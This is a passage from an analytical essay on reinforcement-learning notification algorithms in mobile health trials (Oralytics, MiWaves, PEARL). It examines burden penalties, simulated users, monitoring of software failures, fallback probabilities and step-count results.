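| Good brusher, heavily prompted | 130 | 0.85 | 200 | 120 |
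| Poor brusher, heavily prompted | 60 | 0.85 | 100 | 40 |

These penalties are large. If a good brusher would average 130 without a prompt, a prompt can add at most 50, because the score stops at 180. A penalty of 80 or 100 always exceeds that gain. A user at 0.60 drops below the threshold after roughly a day without prompts, and prompts then carry no penalty. For good brushers, the penalty therefore resembles a cap of about one prompt a day.

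Poor brushers get much less protection, because the app can send each of them about eleven prompts a week without lowering the reward. The designers believed that good brushers would get annoyed sooner, and good brushers also have less to gain. Sending more prompts to the people who need them most is defensible, but a poor brusher may find eleven a week as irritating as anyone else would.

### How the cost replaces planning

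An algorithm that plans ahead can use the Bellman equation, which values an action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted value of the state it leads to. Let $V(S_{t+1})$ be the total brushing score that the best policy can expect from the next decision point onwards, and let $\gamma$ be the discount on later rewards. Sending a prompt is then worthwhile when

$$\mathbb{E}[Q_t \mid \text{send}] - \mathbb{E}[Q_t \mid \text{silence}] \;>\; \gamma\,\Big(\mathbb{E}[V(S_{t+1}) \mid \text{silence}] - \mathbb{E}[V(S_{t+1}) \mid \text{send}]\Big).$$

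The left side is the brushing gained now, and the right side is the future brushing lost because the person has become more tired of messages or more used to them. This loss corresponds to $\eta$ in HeartSteps. When the designers subtract $C_t$ from the reward, the bandit favours sending only if the immediate gain exceeds $C_t$. $C_t$ therefore replaces the right side, so the algorithm does not have to learn $V$.

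Trella and colleagues call $C_t$ a "crude proxy" for the lost future value, which is fair. The real loss would probably grow gradually with prompting and differ between people. It would also shrink towards the end of the trial, when few later prompts remain to lose their effect. The Oralytics cost jumps from 0 to 100 at a threshold and follows the same rule for everyone, on day 70 as on day 10. Unlike the HeartSteps cost, it takes into account how well the person has been doing.

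In practice, the algorithm applies the cost less sharply than the formula specifies. It learns from rewards that include the deduction, but its linear regression cannot reproduce the sudden jump at the thresholds. As a result, it applies some of the penalty to people below the thresholds and less than the full penalty to people above them. The cost had no influence in the first weeks of the trial because, until shortly after the 15th participant joined, the algorithm relied on starting estimates that the team had fitted to brushing scores without the deduction.

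### Simulated users who tire at the designers' thresholds

The team chose the weights by trying many combinations on simulated users. They fitted a model to each of the 13 people then in another brushing study, ROBAS 3, and drew 72 users from these models for each simulated trial. A prompt could make a simulated user more likely to brush, and likely to brush for longer. The size of these effects varied between users.

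Simulated users became habituated when they met either condition in the cost formula, which was recent prompting above 0.5 for a good brusher or above 0.8 for anyone. The effect of later prompts then fell to 80%, 50% or 0% of its original size, depending on the simulation. If the condition still held when the simulator checked a week later, the effect shrank further. Otherwise, the user recovered completely.

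The team ran each setting 100 times. A burden cost of zero gave the worst results at all three strengths of habituation, both for the average user and for the user at the 25th percentile. The best weights varied across these cases and were generally higher when habituation was stronger, so the team chose 100 for each part as a compromise.

The penalty's benefit in simulation is weaker evidence for the cost than it appears, because the simulator triggers habituation at exactly the thresholds in the cost formula. The penalty therefore discouraged prompts just when they would do lasting damage. Real people might tire at a much lower rate of prompting, or after one badly timed message, or not at all. Neither ROBAS study had sent any prompts, so the designers had no data on how people respond to them and had to assume when prompts become a burden.

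The simulations also left out users who never habituate, the case least favourable to a penalty. The simulator did not allow a prompt to reduce brushing in the same session, so another prompt would never have harmed these users. A burden cost could only have withheld useful prompts from them, and its best weight would have been zero.

The simulations support only a conditional claim: if people tire at about the assumed levels, a bandit does better with a burden cost than without one, and the exact weights matter less than having some cost. That is useful to know before a trial, but a harder test would have kept the cost formula fixed while varying the thresholds at which simulated users tire. The team did something similar when it deliberately gave the algorithm's prediction model different features from the simulator's.

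### Judging a policy by its worse-off users

The average brushing time can rise even when a policy makes some users worse off. Suppose a policy adds 20 seconds per session for the half of users who already brush well, but takes away 5 seconds for the half who brush badly. The average rises by 7.5 seconds, although the people most at risk of dental disease are worse off. The Oralytics team therefore also looked at the 25th percentile of the simulated users' total brushing scores.

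This changed which weights looked best. For the user at the 25th percentile, the best weight on the first part of the cost was zero. Such users rarely brush well enough to incur that part, but because the algorithm uses a shared policy and a linear regression, penalties incurred by good brushers can reduce the prompts that poor brushers get. The average user did better with some weight on the first part, except when habituation was mild. By choosing a weight of 100, the team accepted a small loss for users at the 25th percentile in return for a gain for the average user.

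The team applied the same test when deciding whether to pool everyone's data. Trella and colleagues ran 12 simulated environments based on 31 people from ROBAS 3. With the update schedule and slope that the team later deployed, pooling gave a higher average than not pooling in all 12 environments and a higher 25th percentile in 11. In one environment, pooling raised the average from 70.6 to 71.8 seconds and the 25th percentile from 31.8 to 33.6. The standard errors on the two 25th percentile figures are each over a second, so that difference could be chance.

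The 25th percentile identifies people who brush badly, but they are not necessarily the people the app burdens most. Someone who brushes well but dreads the notifications ranks near the top. To protect such users, designers would have to rank people by annoyance, measured by self-reports or by how often they dismiss prompts, for example.

### A pilot that did not fit the theory

Before the main trial, nine people used a test version for 35 days, which gave the team its first data on how people respond to the prompts. The data did not support the penalty, because recent prompting was associated with longer brushing.

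The pilot also suggested that a prompt could reduce brushing in the same session. In the fitted models, a prompt reduced brushing by an average of 57 seconds on mornings when participants had not opened the app the day before and their recent brushing and prompting were at mid-range levels. Most of this reduction disappeared if they had opened the app the day before.

Trella and colleagues considered a negative effect "nonsensical", which made them doubt the rest of the pilot data too. They kept the penalty but cut its two weights from 100 each to 80 and 40, which still did well in simulations. They also set the algorithm's starting estimate of the negative effect to zero.

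It was reasonable not to rely on nine people. But a prompt could plausibly reduce brushing, since an irritated person might stop early or skip the session. The learning algorithm could still detect such an effect during the trial. The simulators could not represent it, so the team chose the weights as if a prompt could do harm only by weakening the response to later ones.

### The trial of 2023 and 2024

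The main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. The algorithm kept the probability of a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, and used about 0.3 when it estimated that a prompt would not affect the reward. The minimum of 0.2 guaranteed an average of at least 28 prompts per person over the 70 days. Participants received prompts at 34% of decision points, or about 48 each.

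At that rate, the burden cost seldom applied. In Trella and colleagues' analysis, the third quartile of recent prompting was 45%, and that of recent brushing was about 100 seconds. Both are below the lowest thresholds in the cost formula, so sending a prompt carried no cost at roughly three quarters or more of decision points. A penalty that rarely applies can still deter behaviour, but this algorithm could learn about the penalty only by incurring it. The low default probability of 0.3 probably limited prompts more than the cost did.

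Did the algorithm learn when prompts help? The team examined 16 situations, using the same kind of test for luck that Ghosh and colleagues had applied to HeartSteps. An error in saving data had left 72 participants for this analysis. Three of the situations were:

| Time | Recent brushing | Recent prompting | Opened app the day before | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 28 seconds | 20% | No | Prompts help, and luck is an unlikely explanation |
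| Morning | 100 seconds | 45% | Yes | Prompts do not help, and luck is an unlikely explanation |
| Morning | 28 seconds | 45% | No | Prompts seemed to help, but probably by luck |

The first two rows fit the designers' belief that prompts are most effective for people who brush little and have received few messages. But the rows don't show that frequent prompting tired anyone, because time of day, brushing and app use also differ between them.

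Participants did not brush in 48% of the half-day periods. When they did, their quality score averaged 131 seconds, above the recommended two minutes. The main problem was therefore missed sessions rather than short ones. On these figures, a prompt has to raise the chance of brushing by about 30 percentage points to gain 40 seconds, which is the amount the trial's cost formula subtracts for prompting a poor brusher who has already received many prompts.

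Every participant had the toothbrush and the app, so the trial cannot show whether Oralytics as a whole improves brushing. Researchers can still estimate how a prompt affects brushing, but Trella and colleagues left that planned primary analysis to later work.

Data from the trial have at least replaced some assumptions. Gazi and colleagues describe simulators that researchers rebuild after each deployment and use to choose the algorithm for the next one. The Oralytics team's simulator, built from the trial, includes responses to real prompts and lets a prompt's effect depend on recent prompting. The team could use it to check whether people's responses weaken near 0.5 or 0.8, or at all. It still does not allow a prompt to reduce brushing in the same session.

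### Prompts that arrived after brushing

Participants had stated their usual brushing times at the start, and the system never revised them. In *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026) checked these times against the toothbrush records of 69 participants. For 1,808 of the app's 3,319 prompts, the participant also brushed in the same half of the day, but 47.6% of those prompts, or about a quarter of the total, arrived after the brushing. Fewer than three in ten of all prompts came before a brushing session in the same half-day, and participants brushed an average of 2.2 hours later.

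Trella and colleagues write that the app delivered the prompts within the hour before the usual brushing time, but Gullapalli and colleagues write that it delivered them at the usual time. If the second account is right, the timing could explain why almost half came too late, since people probably brush earlier than usual about as often as later.

The burden cost depends only on how many prompts the app has sent, so a well-timed prompt counts the same as a useless one. Better timing could make each interruption more worthwhile without changing their number. Gullapalli and colleagues' method estimates when each person will brush and how uncertain that estimate is, updating both as new sessions come in. It uses these to choose a time for a possible prompt, and a separate policy then decides whether to send one.

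The evaluation uses "coverage", which counts a scheduled time as a success if the person brushes within a set number of hours afterwards. Adaptive times consistently achieved better coverage than the fixed ones, both on the trial's records and in simulations. However, coverage does not measure benefit, because an app could score well by prompting people just before they were going to brush anyway.

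The team is now using adaptive timing in a follow-up randomised controlled trial, and preliminary results agree with the earlier tests. The new trial's control group should also allow a comparison that was not possible in the first trial.

### Gifts, donations and gentle wording

The prompts rarely tell people to brush. *Developing Message Strategies to Engage Racial and Ethnic Minority Groups* (Carpenter, Greer and colleagues, 2023) describes three strategies, and the app chose among them at random with equal probability. One offers a 50-cent gift for the participant's "prize account", and another offers 50 cents to a charity the participant has chosen. The third appeals to curiosity, either with a question such as "Do you ever have mouth sores?" or an invitation to look at recent brushing results.

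People receive the gifts whether or not they brush. The designers rely on reciprocity, the tendency to return a favour, and the charity version is meant to strengthen the sense of indebtedness. At the trial's average rate, someone who redeemed every gift would have received only about $8 and raised about the same for charity. Still, the app calls the gift unconditional while its designers count on people feeling that they owe something, which comes close to manipulation, particularly when many of the intended users have low incomes.

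The researchers wanted people to feel that they had a choice, so they required invitations to view brushing results to be phrased as suggestions, such as "consider viewing your brushing statistics", and ruled out commands such as "you must check your brushing statistics now". All messages had to be positive, and no longer than 140 characters so that they took up little attention. The researchers wrote many versions to slow habituation, and according to *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022), the app records each message it delivers so that a user is highly unlikely to get the same one twice.

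Carpenter and colleagues refined the messages with dental residents and students, 150 online workers, and 20 dental patients in two video sessions. The patients, most of them from racial and ethnic minority groups, rated the messages 2.63 out of 3 on average. They preferred plain, friendly language and disliked phrases that sounded insincere, such as "sorry to hear this". This preference sometimes conflicted with the suggestive style. After one comment, the researchers changed "Brush up on your *Oralytics* feedback" to "Click here to view your *Oralytics* feedback", which is clearer but closer to an instruction.

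The sessions provide little evidence about pressure or burden. Patients rated how much they liked each message, but someone can like the offer of a gift and still feel obliged by it. The facilitator asked for suggestions only when somebody disliked a message, so patients may not have mentioned milder reservations. One patient asked for the app's intentions to be clearer, and the researchers responded by stressing that the gift had no conditions.

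Nearly all the messages invite the participant to tap and open the app, and the algorithm depended on this because a phone received new decisions only when the app was opened. Otherwise the phone followed the last schedule it had received, which after two weeks used a fixed probability of 0.5 at every decision point. This averages one prompt a day, more than the typical participant received. Staff also sent a text message if a participant didn't open the app for five days, and phoned after five more. Someone who had tired of Oralytics and stopped opening it could therefore get more contact than before, and the burden cost did not count the texts or calls.

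## MiWaves: prompt limits and safety monitoring in a live trial

MiWaves is an app for people aged 18 to 25 who use cannabis regularly and want to cut down. Its team rewarded the algorithm for getting people to use the app, whereas the HeartSteps and Oralytics teams rewarded theirs for a health behaviour. The MiWaves reward included no penalty for burdening users. To protect users, the team relied on fixed prompt limits and a system that monitored the software throughout the trial.

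### A reward for using the app

The trial ran from March to May 2024 with 122 participants across the United States, each taking part for 30 days. Its protocol, *A mobile health intervention for emerging adults with regular cannabis use* (2024), limited enrollment to people who used cannabis at least three times a week. Every morning and evening, the app prompted participants to report their cannabis use, sleep, stress and other habits. A decision point followed as soon as they completed this check-in or the time for it ran out. Each person therefore had 60 decision points, at which the algorithm chose only whether to send a message. The software drew the content at random from six types. Some messages only needed reading, while others included a link to follow or a question to answer.

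A message sent right after a completed check-in is a small interruption, because the person is already holding the phone. After a missed check-in, the message goes to someone who was busy or had just ignored the app.

Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, define the reward that follows each decision:

| What the participant did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Neither used the app nor completed the check-in | 0 |
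| Browsed the app for more than 10 seconds, but did not complete the check-in | 1 |
| Completed the check-in, and had not thought about or used an idea from the messages | 2 |
| Completed the check-in, and had thought about or used one | 3 |

Cannabis use does not affect this score. Someone who uses cannabis every day but completes every check-in and always thinks about the messages earns the maximum of 180 points, while someone who quits cannabis on day 10 and then abandons the app earns at most 60.

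The third point comes closest to measuring a change in behaviour, but thinking about an idea is enough to earn it, and the idea may be about music or exercise. The point also favours sending messages, because people can only think about messages they have received. The question covers the past day, which includes two decision points, so the algorithm may credit an evening decision with the effect of a morning message.

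The algorithm's state includes reported cannabis use, the time of day and recent engagement. It can therefore learn whether messages increase app use more after someone has used cannabis, but not whether they reduce cannabis use.

Ghosh and colleagues say they assume that higher engagement will lead to lower cannabis use. Some participants' comments support this. *It felt more real* (Ghosh, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a survey at the end of the trial, 34 people mentioned without prompting that the app had made them more aware of their behaviour. One wrote that having to report cannabis use "definitely prompted me to cut down use". But the trial had no comparison group without the app, so it can't show whether the app reduced use.

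Participants completed 77% of check-ins, but reward cards may partly explain this high engagement. Participants earned the cards during the trial and rated the cards' influence on their app use at 2.87 out of 3, compared with 1.93 for graphs of their own habits. An app without the cards could lose many of its users.

The team chose the algorithm by testing 24 versions in nine simulated settings, none of which could have shown that it needed a penalty for user burden. In eight of them, the team adjusted the simulated users to fit its belief that a message never lowers engagement. In four, the effect of messages faded to zero by the last day regardless of how many the app had sent, so sending fewer never kept later messages effective. Unlike the Oralytics simulations, which included an assumption about when people tire of prompts, the MiWaves simulations assumed that prompting does not tire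 them.

As in Oralytics, the main limits were two messages a day and a sending probability between 0.2 and 0.8, which was about 0.3 when the algorithm estimated that a message would have no effect. These probability limits correspond to an average of 12 to 48 messages over the trial.

### What participants thought of the messages

Of the 122 participants, 112 completed the survey, which included direct questions about burden. The other ten may include some of those who liked the app least. About 90% of respondents agreed that two check-ins a day were manageable. On a scale from 1 (too few messages) to 3 (too many), the average answer was 1.95.

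That average could hide two dissatisfied groups, one wanting more messages and the other fewer. The standard deviation of 0.13 that Ghosh and colleagues report can't settle this. It can't be the spread of individual answers, because whole-number answers averaging 1.95 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.22. The written comments do show disagreement. Some people wanted a message after every check-in, while others received messages during work or class. Overall, 27% recalled a message they would have preferred not to get at that time.

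To avoid sending messages during class, the app would need to know more about where people are. Participants rated their comfort with location tracking at 3.5 out of 10, compared with 6.7 for physical activity data. A calendar of busy hours that users fill in themselves would be less intrusive but would take some effort.

The algorithm also treated all messages as equally burdensome. On a scale of 1 to 10, participants rated the effort of reading a message at 3.8, giving an answer at 4.7 and exploring a link at 5.2. Burden could also be emotional. One participant said that some messages "made me feel guilty for my habits", and another found the app condescending. If the participant who felt guilty kept completing check-ins and thinking about the messages, the algorithm would record a 3 each time.

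### Red, yellow and green problems

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the MiWaves and Oralytics teams watched for problems during their trials, grading them red, yellow or green. A red problem harms participants' experience or makes the data less useful for research, and staff must fix it immediately. Examples include too many or too few prompts, or a sending probability outside the permitted range. A yellow problem stops the algorithm from learning or from using its latest rules to make decisions, usually because data are missing or the software has crashed. It is less urgent because the app can often continue with older rules. A green problem only needs to be documented, so that analysts later know which decisions it affected.

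The yellow category covers technical failures but explicitly excludes faulty reasoning, such as poor starting estimates or a failure to adapt when the population changes. The scheme would also miss a poorly chosen reward. For example, the MiWaves algorithm could pass every check while keeping people on the app without reducing their cannabis use.

The MiWaves software emailed staff if a participant received messages at more than 80% or fewer than 20% of decision points over seven days. It also raised an alarm if, at a single decision point, more than 80% of active participants received a message or more than 80% received none. Oralytics staff checked for red problems by hand, using a looser rule that flagged a participant only after seven days with a prompt at every decision point or at none. Under that rule, someone who received 13 of 14 possible prompts would not be flagged.

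Trella and colleagues report that the checks on the number of prompts and on the probabilities never found a problem in either trial. This is unsurprising for the probabilities, because the algorithms' formulas cannot produce a value outside 0.2 to 0.8 unless the software has a bug.

The absence of alarms from the MiWaves checks on message numbers is harder to explain. A week has 14 decision points, and the rule should raise an alarm for anyone who gets 12 or more messages, or two or fewer. With a constant sending probability of 0.3, a person would get two or fewer in about 16% of weeks by chance. A constant probability of 0.5 would trigger the fewest alarms, in about 1.3% of weeks, but that should still have produced about six alarms among 122 participants over four weeks. Perhaps the probabilities varied so much within each week that extreme totals were rare, or the software applied a different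 rule from the published one. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the absence of alarms is weak evidence that nobody received too many messages.

These limits also alerted staff but did not block further prompts. Trella and colleagues write that staff can identify an excessive number of prompts over a week only once the week is over. But the software counts prompts as it sends them, so it could block the twelfth. Analysts would then have to treat the blocked decision points as times when the person was unavailable, because the app could no longer choose at random whether to send a prompt. The trial would lose a little data, but no one would receive more prompts than the limit allowed.

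### What went wrong

The problems that did occur were mostly ordinary software failures:

| Trial | Failure | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| MiWaves | The cloud computer ran low on memory twice, and the algorithm and its database crashed | The team added memory and a new alarm, which later fired once |
| MiWaves | The algorithm crashed during a daily update | It used the previous day's rules until the next update succeeded |
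| MiWaves | After staff removed fraudulent participants, the algorithm's list was out of date, and one participant received the decision meant for another | The team fixed the lists within a day |
| Oralytics | The algorithm crashed on two occasions | Phones used the schedules they had already saved |
| Oralytics | Some participants received blank schedules | Staff noticed how few prompts were scheduled, and the team fixed the fault the next business day |

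The mix-up between participants probably did little harm, because the only decision was whether to send a general message. The same fault would be much more serious in an app that adjusts medication. The mix-up could also distort the research, because if participant A receives B's decision, analysts need the probability that the algorithm used for B, and A's record may show a different one.

Trella and colleagues classify the mix-up as yellow and discuss the blank schedules under green, because the Oralytics algorithm was working correctly. In both cases, the colour depends more on which part of the system failed than on what happened to the participant. Someone who gets no prompts because of a blank schedule has the kind of experience the red category is supposed to prevent. A scheme meant to protect users would do better to grade the effect on them first and then record the cause.

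The blank schedules also show why automatic checks are not enough. They occurred because the software that passed schedules to the phones did not wait long enough to collect them all. Staff found the fault by noticing that the numbers looked wrong.

### A coin toss or silence

If the MiWaves algorithm failed to make a decision, another part of the software sent a message with probability 0.5. Oralytics first fell back on the schedule saved on the phone, and used a probability of 0.5 if the algorithm could not build a schedule. Both teams also kept faulty data out of the algorithm's updates. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the monitoring paper, explains that when the algorithm fails, people should still receive prompts with a probability that is reasonable in their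 situation.

A fallback probability of 0.5 was probably not reasonable for everyone. When the MiWaves algorithm was working, it sent a message with a probability of about 0.3 if it predicted that the message would have no effect, and the probability could go as low as 0.2. A crash therefore raised the chance of a message for the people who seemed to benefit least. The table below compares possible fallbacks during an outage. The last column shows how much each decision contributes to an estimate of the average effect of messages. This contribution is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of sending a message, if the results are equally noisy with and without a message.

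| Fallback | Messages expected in one day | In two weeks | Information per decision, compared with 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.5 | 1.0 | 14 | 100% |
| Probability 0.3 | 0.6 | 8.4 | 84% |
| Probability 0.2 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 64% |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The choice of fallback probability hardly matters to users during a one-day outage, but over two weeks, a probability of 0.5 would send more than eight extra messages to someone who normally gets the minimum. A fallback of 0.3 would have matched the algorithm's default and kept most of the information. An even better option could be to reuse each person's last valid probability for a few days and then stop sending messages.

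For research, sending prompts at random during an outage is better than sending none, as long as the software records the probability it used. Sending none leaves no prompted moments to compare. If staff document an outage in which no prompts were sent, analysts can exclude that period and lose only some precision. Otherwise, analysts may mistake the missing prompts for the algorithm's decisions not to send any.

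When a failure leaves the software unable to determine whether it may contact a user, sending nothing is safer for the user. The software may have lost the information that the person is driving, has turned on do-not-disturb or has left the trial. It may also have lost count of the messages it has already sent, and could repeat them. In these cases, respecting the limit matters more than collecting a data point.

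Failing to send a prompt is more dangerous when people depend on it, as with a reminder to take essential medication. But sending prompts with probability 0.5 is a poor fallback there too, because it would leave out about half the reminders. The app should send the standard reminder every time and alert a human if it can't. A fallback of 0.5 suits a research trial of low-risk messages, in which nobody yet knows whether a message is better than none and the software can still check that the person is available. A commercial app that isn't running an experiment has little reason to randomize its prompts.

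### Publishing the limits

MiWaves is unusually easy to examine because its designers published the reward, the sending limits and many of the failures. In 2026, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* called for the same openness across the field. It asks researchers to publish randomisation probabilities as part of the policy, along with the burden limits and availability conditions mentioned earlier. Two apps with the same learning algorithm can treat people very differently if one must send a prompt at least 20% of the time and the other may stop sending them.

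*The Evidence Ladder* proposes an "evidence card" for each study. The card would list every part of the reward, every hard and soft constraint, and the people who helped choose them. It would also explain how the team responds to incidents and who is responsible for approving the system. If the reward uses a substitute for the health outcome, the card should give the evidence connecting the two. The MiWaves team would have to list an assumption instead. Under the proposal, researchers would also test how the policy changes when they alter important reward weights. For MiWaves, they could compare the current policy with one that gives points for days without cannabis. That reward would also be flawed, because participants report their own use and might learn to under-report it.

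A card written for researchers would be little help to a 19-year-old deciding whether to install the app. Guan, Amara and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 adaptive interventions for people aged 10 to 25, 24 of which addressed substance use, in *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations*. The studies seldom discussed the ethics of specific design features and did not make clear how teams explained automated decisions to young users. None discussed whether people could consent separately to the use of different kinds of data in those decisions. The studies also rarely measured fatigue explicitly.

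These findings concern what researchers reported, and some teams may have explained more to participants than they published. Readers can't tell which teams did, which is a reason to have a reporting standard.

Guan and colleagues also discussed the results with five young people who had not worked on the review. The five criticised frequent notifications and wanted to choose which features to use and which data to share. The review's young co-authors called the problem an "engagement paradox", because constant adaptation meant to keep people involved can drive them away by taking control from them. Five people are too few to represent young people in general, especially since the young people involved in the review included health activists and policy advocates. Still, their concerns match some of the complaints from MiWaves participants, who could not change their check-in times after the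 trial started.

Guan and colleagues suggest a settings page where users choose how often the app contacts them and can withdraw permission for each type of data at any time. This would make trials harder to analyse, because participants would no longer all receive the same programme. To address this, they suggest randomising messages within each person's limits and recording changes to those limits as data. When a participant lowers the limit from two messages a day to one, researchers learn something about burden that the MiWaves reward could not capture.

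## PEARL: one Fitbit nudge a day, with no option to stay silent

In PEARL (Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning), Google's walking trial, the algorithm had to send each user one message, or "nudge", every day for 60 days. It learned only which message to send and when, whereas the algorithms in HeartSteps, Oralytics and MiWaves could choose to send nothing at a decision point.

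The trial ran in 2024 inside the app for Fitbit activity trackers. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13,463 American adults enrolled without pay, all of whom said they averaged fewer than 8,000 steps a day. Google randomly assigned them to four groups of about 3,400. The control group received no nudges. The random group received nudges chosen by chance, the fixed group received nudges chosen by a rule based on a survey at the start, and the fourth group received nudges chosen by the algorithm. According to Android Central's *Fitbit looks to keep users active through 'Walk Mate' notifications*, the programme told people to expect one notification a day, so everyone who joined, including the control group, had accepted that frequency.

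### Twelve actions, all of them nudges

The nudges had six themes: ability, planning, physical opportunity, social opportunity, perceived benefit and prioritization. These came from a theory that explains behaviour by people's capability, opportunity and motivation. The app could send a nudge at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m., which gave the algorithm 12 actions. The library held about 155 messages across the six themes. Once the software had picked a theme, it chose one of that theme's messages at random to slow habituation.

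The algorithm was a contextual bandit. Each night, it used details such as each user's age, survey answers, recent steps and ratings of earlier nudges to predict the reward of each of the 12 actions for that user. It usually chose the action with the highest predicted reward. The team retrained it every week on data pooled from everyone in the learning group.

The reward was the relative change in steps over the 24 hours after the nudge:

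$$r = \frac{y - y_0}{y_0},$$

where $y$ is the number of steps in those 24 hours and $y_0$ is the person's average from the month before the trial, calculated separately for weekdays and weekends and for morning and afternoon nudges. If Marta normally takes 5,000 steps on a weekday and takes 5,500 after a nudge, the reward is 0.10. Someone who normally takes 2,500 and adds the same 500 steps earns 0.20. Gains by the least active people therefore counted for more in the algorithm's training, although the trial's main outcome counted every step equally.

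The 24-hour windows sometimes overlapped. If Marta got one nudge at 3 p.m. on Monday and the next at 6 a.m. on Tuesday, her steps between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. on Tuesday counted toward both nudges.

Lee and colleagues are inconsistent about how often the software picked an action at random. It could have been on 20% to 30% of days or on 70% to 80%. The lower range is more likely, because they call the smaller of their two settings the more exploratory one.

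### Why the algorithm could not learn to leave someone alone

Švihrová and colleagues advise designers to use information about a person's situation to decide whether to intervene at all. *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* likewise includes when to abstain among the basic decisions in designing a JITAI. PEARL's designers made that decision once for everyone, so the system had no option to skip the daily nudge.

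Suppose Marta is tired of the nudges, and the 12 predicted rewards for tomorrow range from −0.09 to −0.04. The algorithm sends the nudge with the highest prediction, −0.04. The negative predictions could mean that the nudges do harm, or that she is walking less because she is busy at work. To tell which, the algorithm would need to compare days with and without a nudge, but nobody in its group had any planned days without one.

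A burden cost like the one in Oralytics would not have helped. If the designers had subtracted the same amount $c$ from the reward of every nudge, the ranking would have stayed the same:

$$\arg\max_a\,(\hat r_a - c) = \arg\max_a\,\hat r_a .$$

A penalty for interrupting users changes an algorithm's behaviour only if the algorithm can choose a less disruptive option. PEARL's algorithm could not choose to stay silent, so only the cap of one nudge a day limited interruptions. The cap was also a minimum, because the app sent a nudge every day even when it predicted no benefit.

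The limit of one nudge a day did not apply to the Fitbit app's other notifications, such as reminders to move, which continued as usual. Users could dismiss a nudge or turn notifications off in the app's settings. The software did not check whether someone was available, and half the actions were for 6 a.m. Even the fixed group's rule, which used people's stated time preferences, sent about 30% of nudges at the other time. Someone in that group who had asked for afternoons would have received about 18 of the 60 nudges at 6 a.m.

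The control group's data could have given a rough estimate of what people do without nudges. But that group had never received any, so its data could not show how someone responds to a day off after a month of daily messages. Measuring that response requires a thirteenth action, "send nothing", chosen at random on some days.

Even then, the algorithm would have learned little about any one person. Suppose it had sent no nudge on a random fifth of days (12 of 60), and Marta's daily total varied with a standard deviation of 2,000 steps. Comparing her 12 days without a nudge to the other 48 would give a standard error of about 645 steps, roughly three times the average effect in the trial. Pooled data could still have been used to identify the kinds of people who gain nothing from nudges. For individuals, a simple rule would have been more practical, such as pausing after several thumbs-down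 ratings in a row.

A silent option doesn't protect users by itself either. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar bandit, DIAMANTE, which sent texts for 24 weeks to people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. Each day, it chose a message about the person's steps and a motivational message, and it could leave out either.

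| Group | Left out the message about steps | Left out the motivational message | Average messages a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.5% | 24.3% | 1.56 |
| Learning algorithm | 6.0% | 9.3% | 1.85 |

The algorithm left users without a message much less often than random selection did. If its two choices were independent, a user had about one day with neither message in the 24 weeks, compared with eight in the random group.

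It may have been right to send more. The learning group's estimated daily steps rose by 606 over the trial, compared with 59 in the random group, although the learning group took far fewer steps on the first day and so had more room to improve. But the algorithm's reward was the next day's step count, which did not account for burden.

### Which comparisons were primary

PEARL's main outcome was the change in average daily steps from the month before the trial to its second month. Lee and colleagues analysed data from 7,711 people. The table shows how much that change differed between groups, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

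| Comparison | Month 1 | Month 2 | 95% interval, month 2 | Primary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning vs control | +296 | +210 | 46 to 374 | No |
| Learning vs random | +218 | +147 | −15 to 309 | Yes |
| Learning vs fixed | +238 | +135 | −25 to 295 | Yes |
| Random vs control | +78 | +63 | −102 to 228 | Yes |
| Fixed vs random | −20 | +12 | −148 to 172 | Yes |
| Fixed vs control | +58 | +75 | −87 to 237 | No |

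None of the four primary comparisons was statistically significant. The smallest p-value was about 0.2 after correction for the four tests. The abstract presents the 210-step advantage over the control group as part of the primary analyses, but the methods section does not list it among them. Its uncorrected p-value was 0.01, which the same correction would have raised to about 0.06 if it had been a fifth primary comparison.

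The 210-step increase over no nudges combines two effects. Random nudges added 63 steps, and letting the algorithm choose the nudges added another 147. Random and learned nudges interrupt people equally often, so the 147 steps, if real, required no extra interruptions. The 63 steps are the effect of the interruption alone, and the trial could not distinguish them from zero.

Most of the increase in walking would probably have happened without the nudges. The learning group averaged 490 more steps a day in the second month than before the trial, but the control group, which received no nudges, also gained 289. Spring weather and the motivation that led people to join may have contributed. The trial also selected people during a month when they were walking less than 8,000 steps a day, and some would have returned to a higher level anyway.

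It is unclear whether the algorithm's advantage faded, as the effect of prompts did in HeartSteps. It fell from 296 to 210 steps between the two months, which Lee and colleagues attribute partly to a reward that ignored whether people would stay engaged. However, in their day-by-day model the advantage declined by only 0.6 steps a day, which could easily be chance. The article's "sustained" increase of 208 steps is that model's estimate for the start of the trial, and by day 60 the estimate falls to about 172. Lee and colleagues also warn that the model's estimates are less certain than they appear, because the algorithm used each person's responses to choose nudges for others.

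The commentary *Is it Time to Better Harness Artificial Intelligence for Improving Lifestyle Behaviours?* states that PEARL's algorithm led to 200 to 300 more steps than random or fixed nudges after both one and two months. This range is correct for the first month but too high for the second.

### Ratings, complaints and the exit survey

The trial did not measure burden directly, but users could give each nudge a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and add a comment. They rated 92,945 nudges, probably no more than about a quarter of those sent. Thumbs-down made up 10% of ratings for ability nudges, 12% for perceived benefit, 17% for social opportunity and 21% for physical opportunity. Someone who swipes a nudge away in irritation leaves no rating, so annoyance could be more common than these figures suggest.

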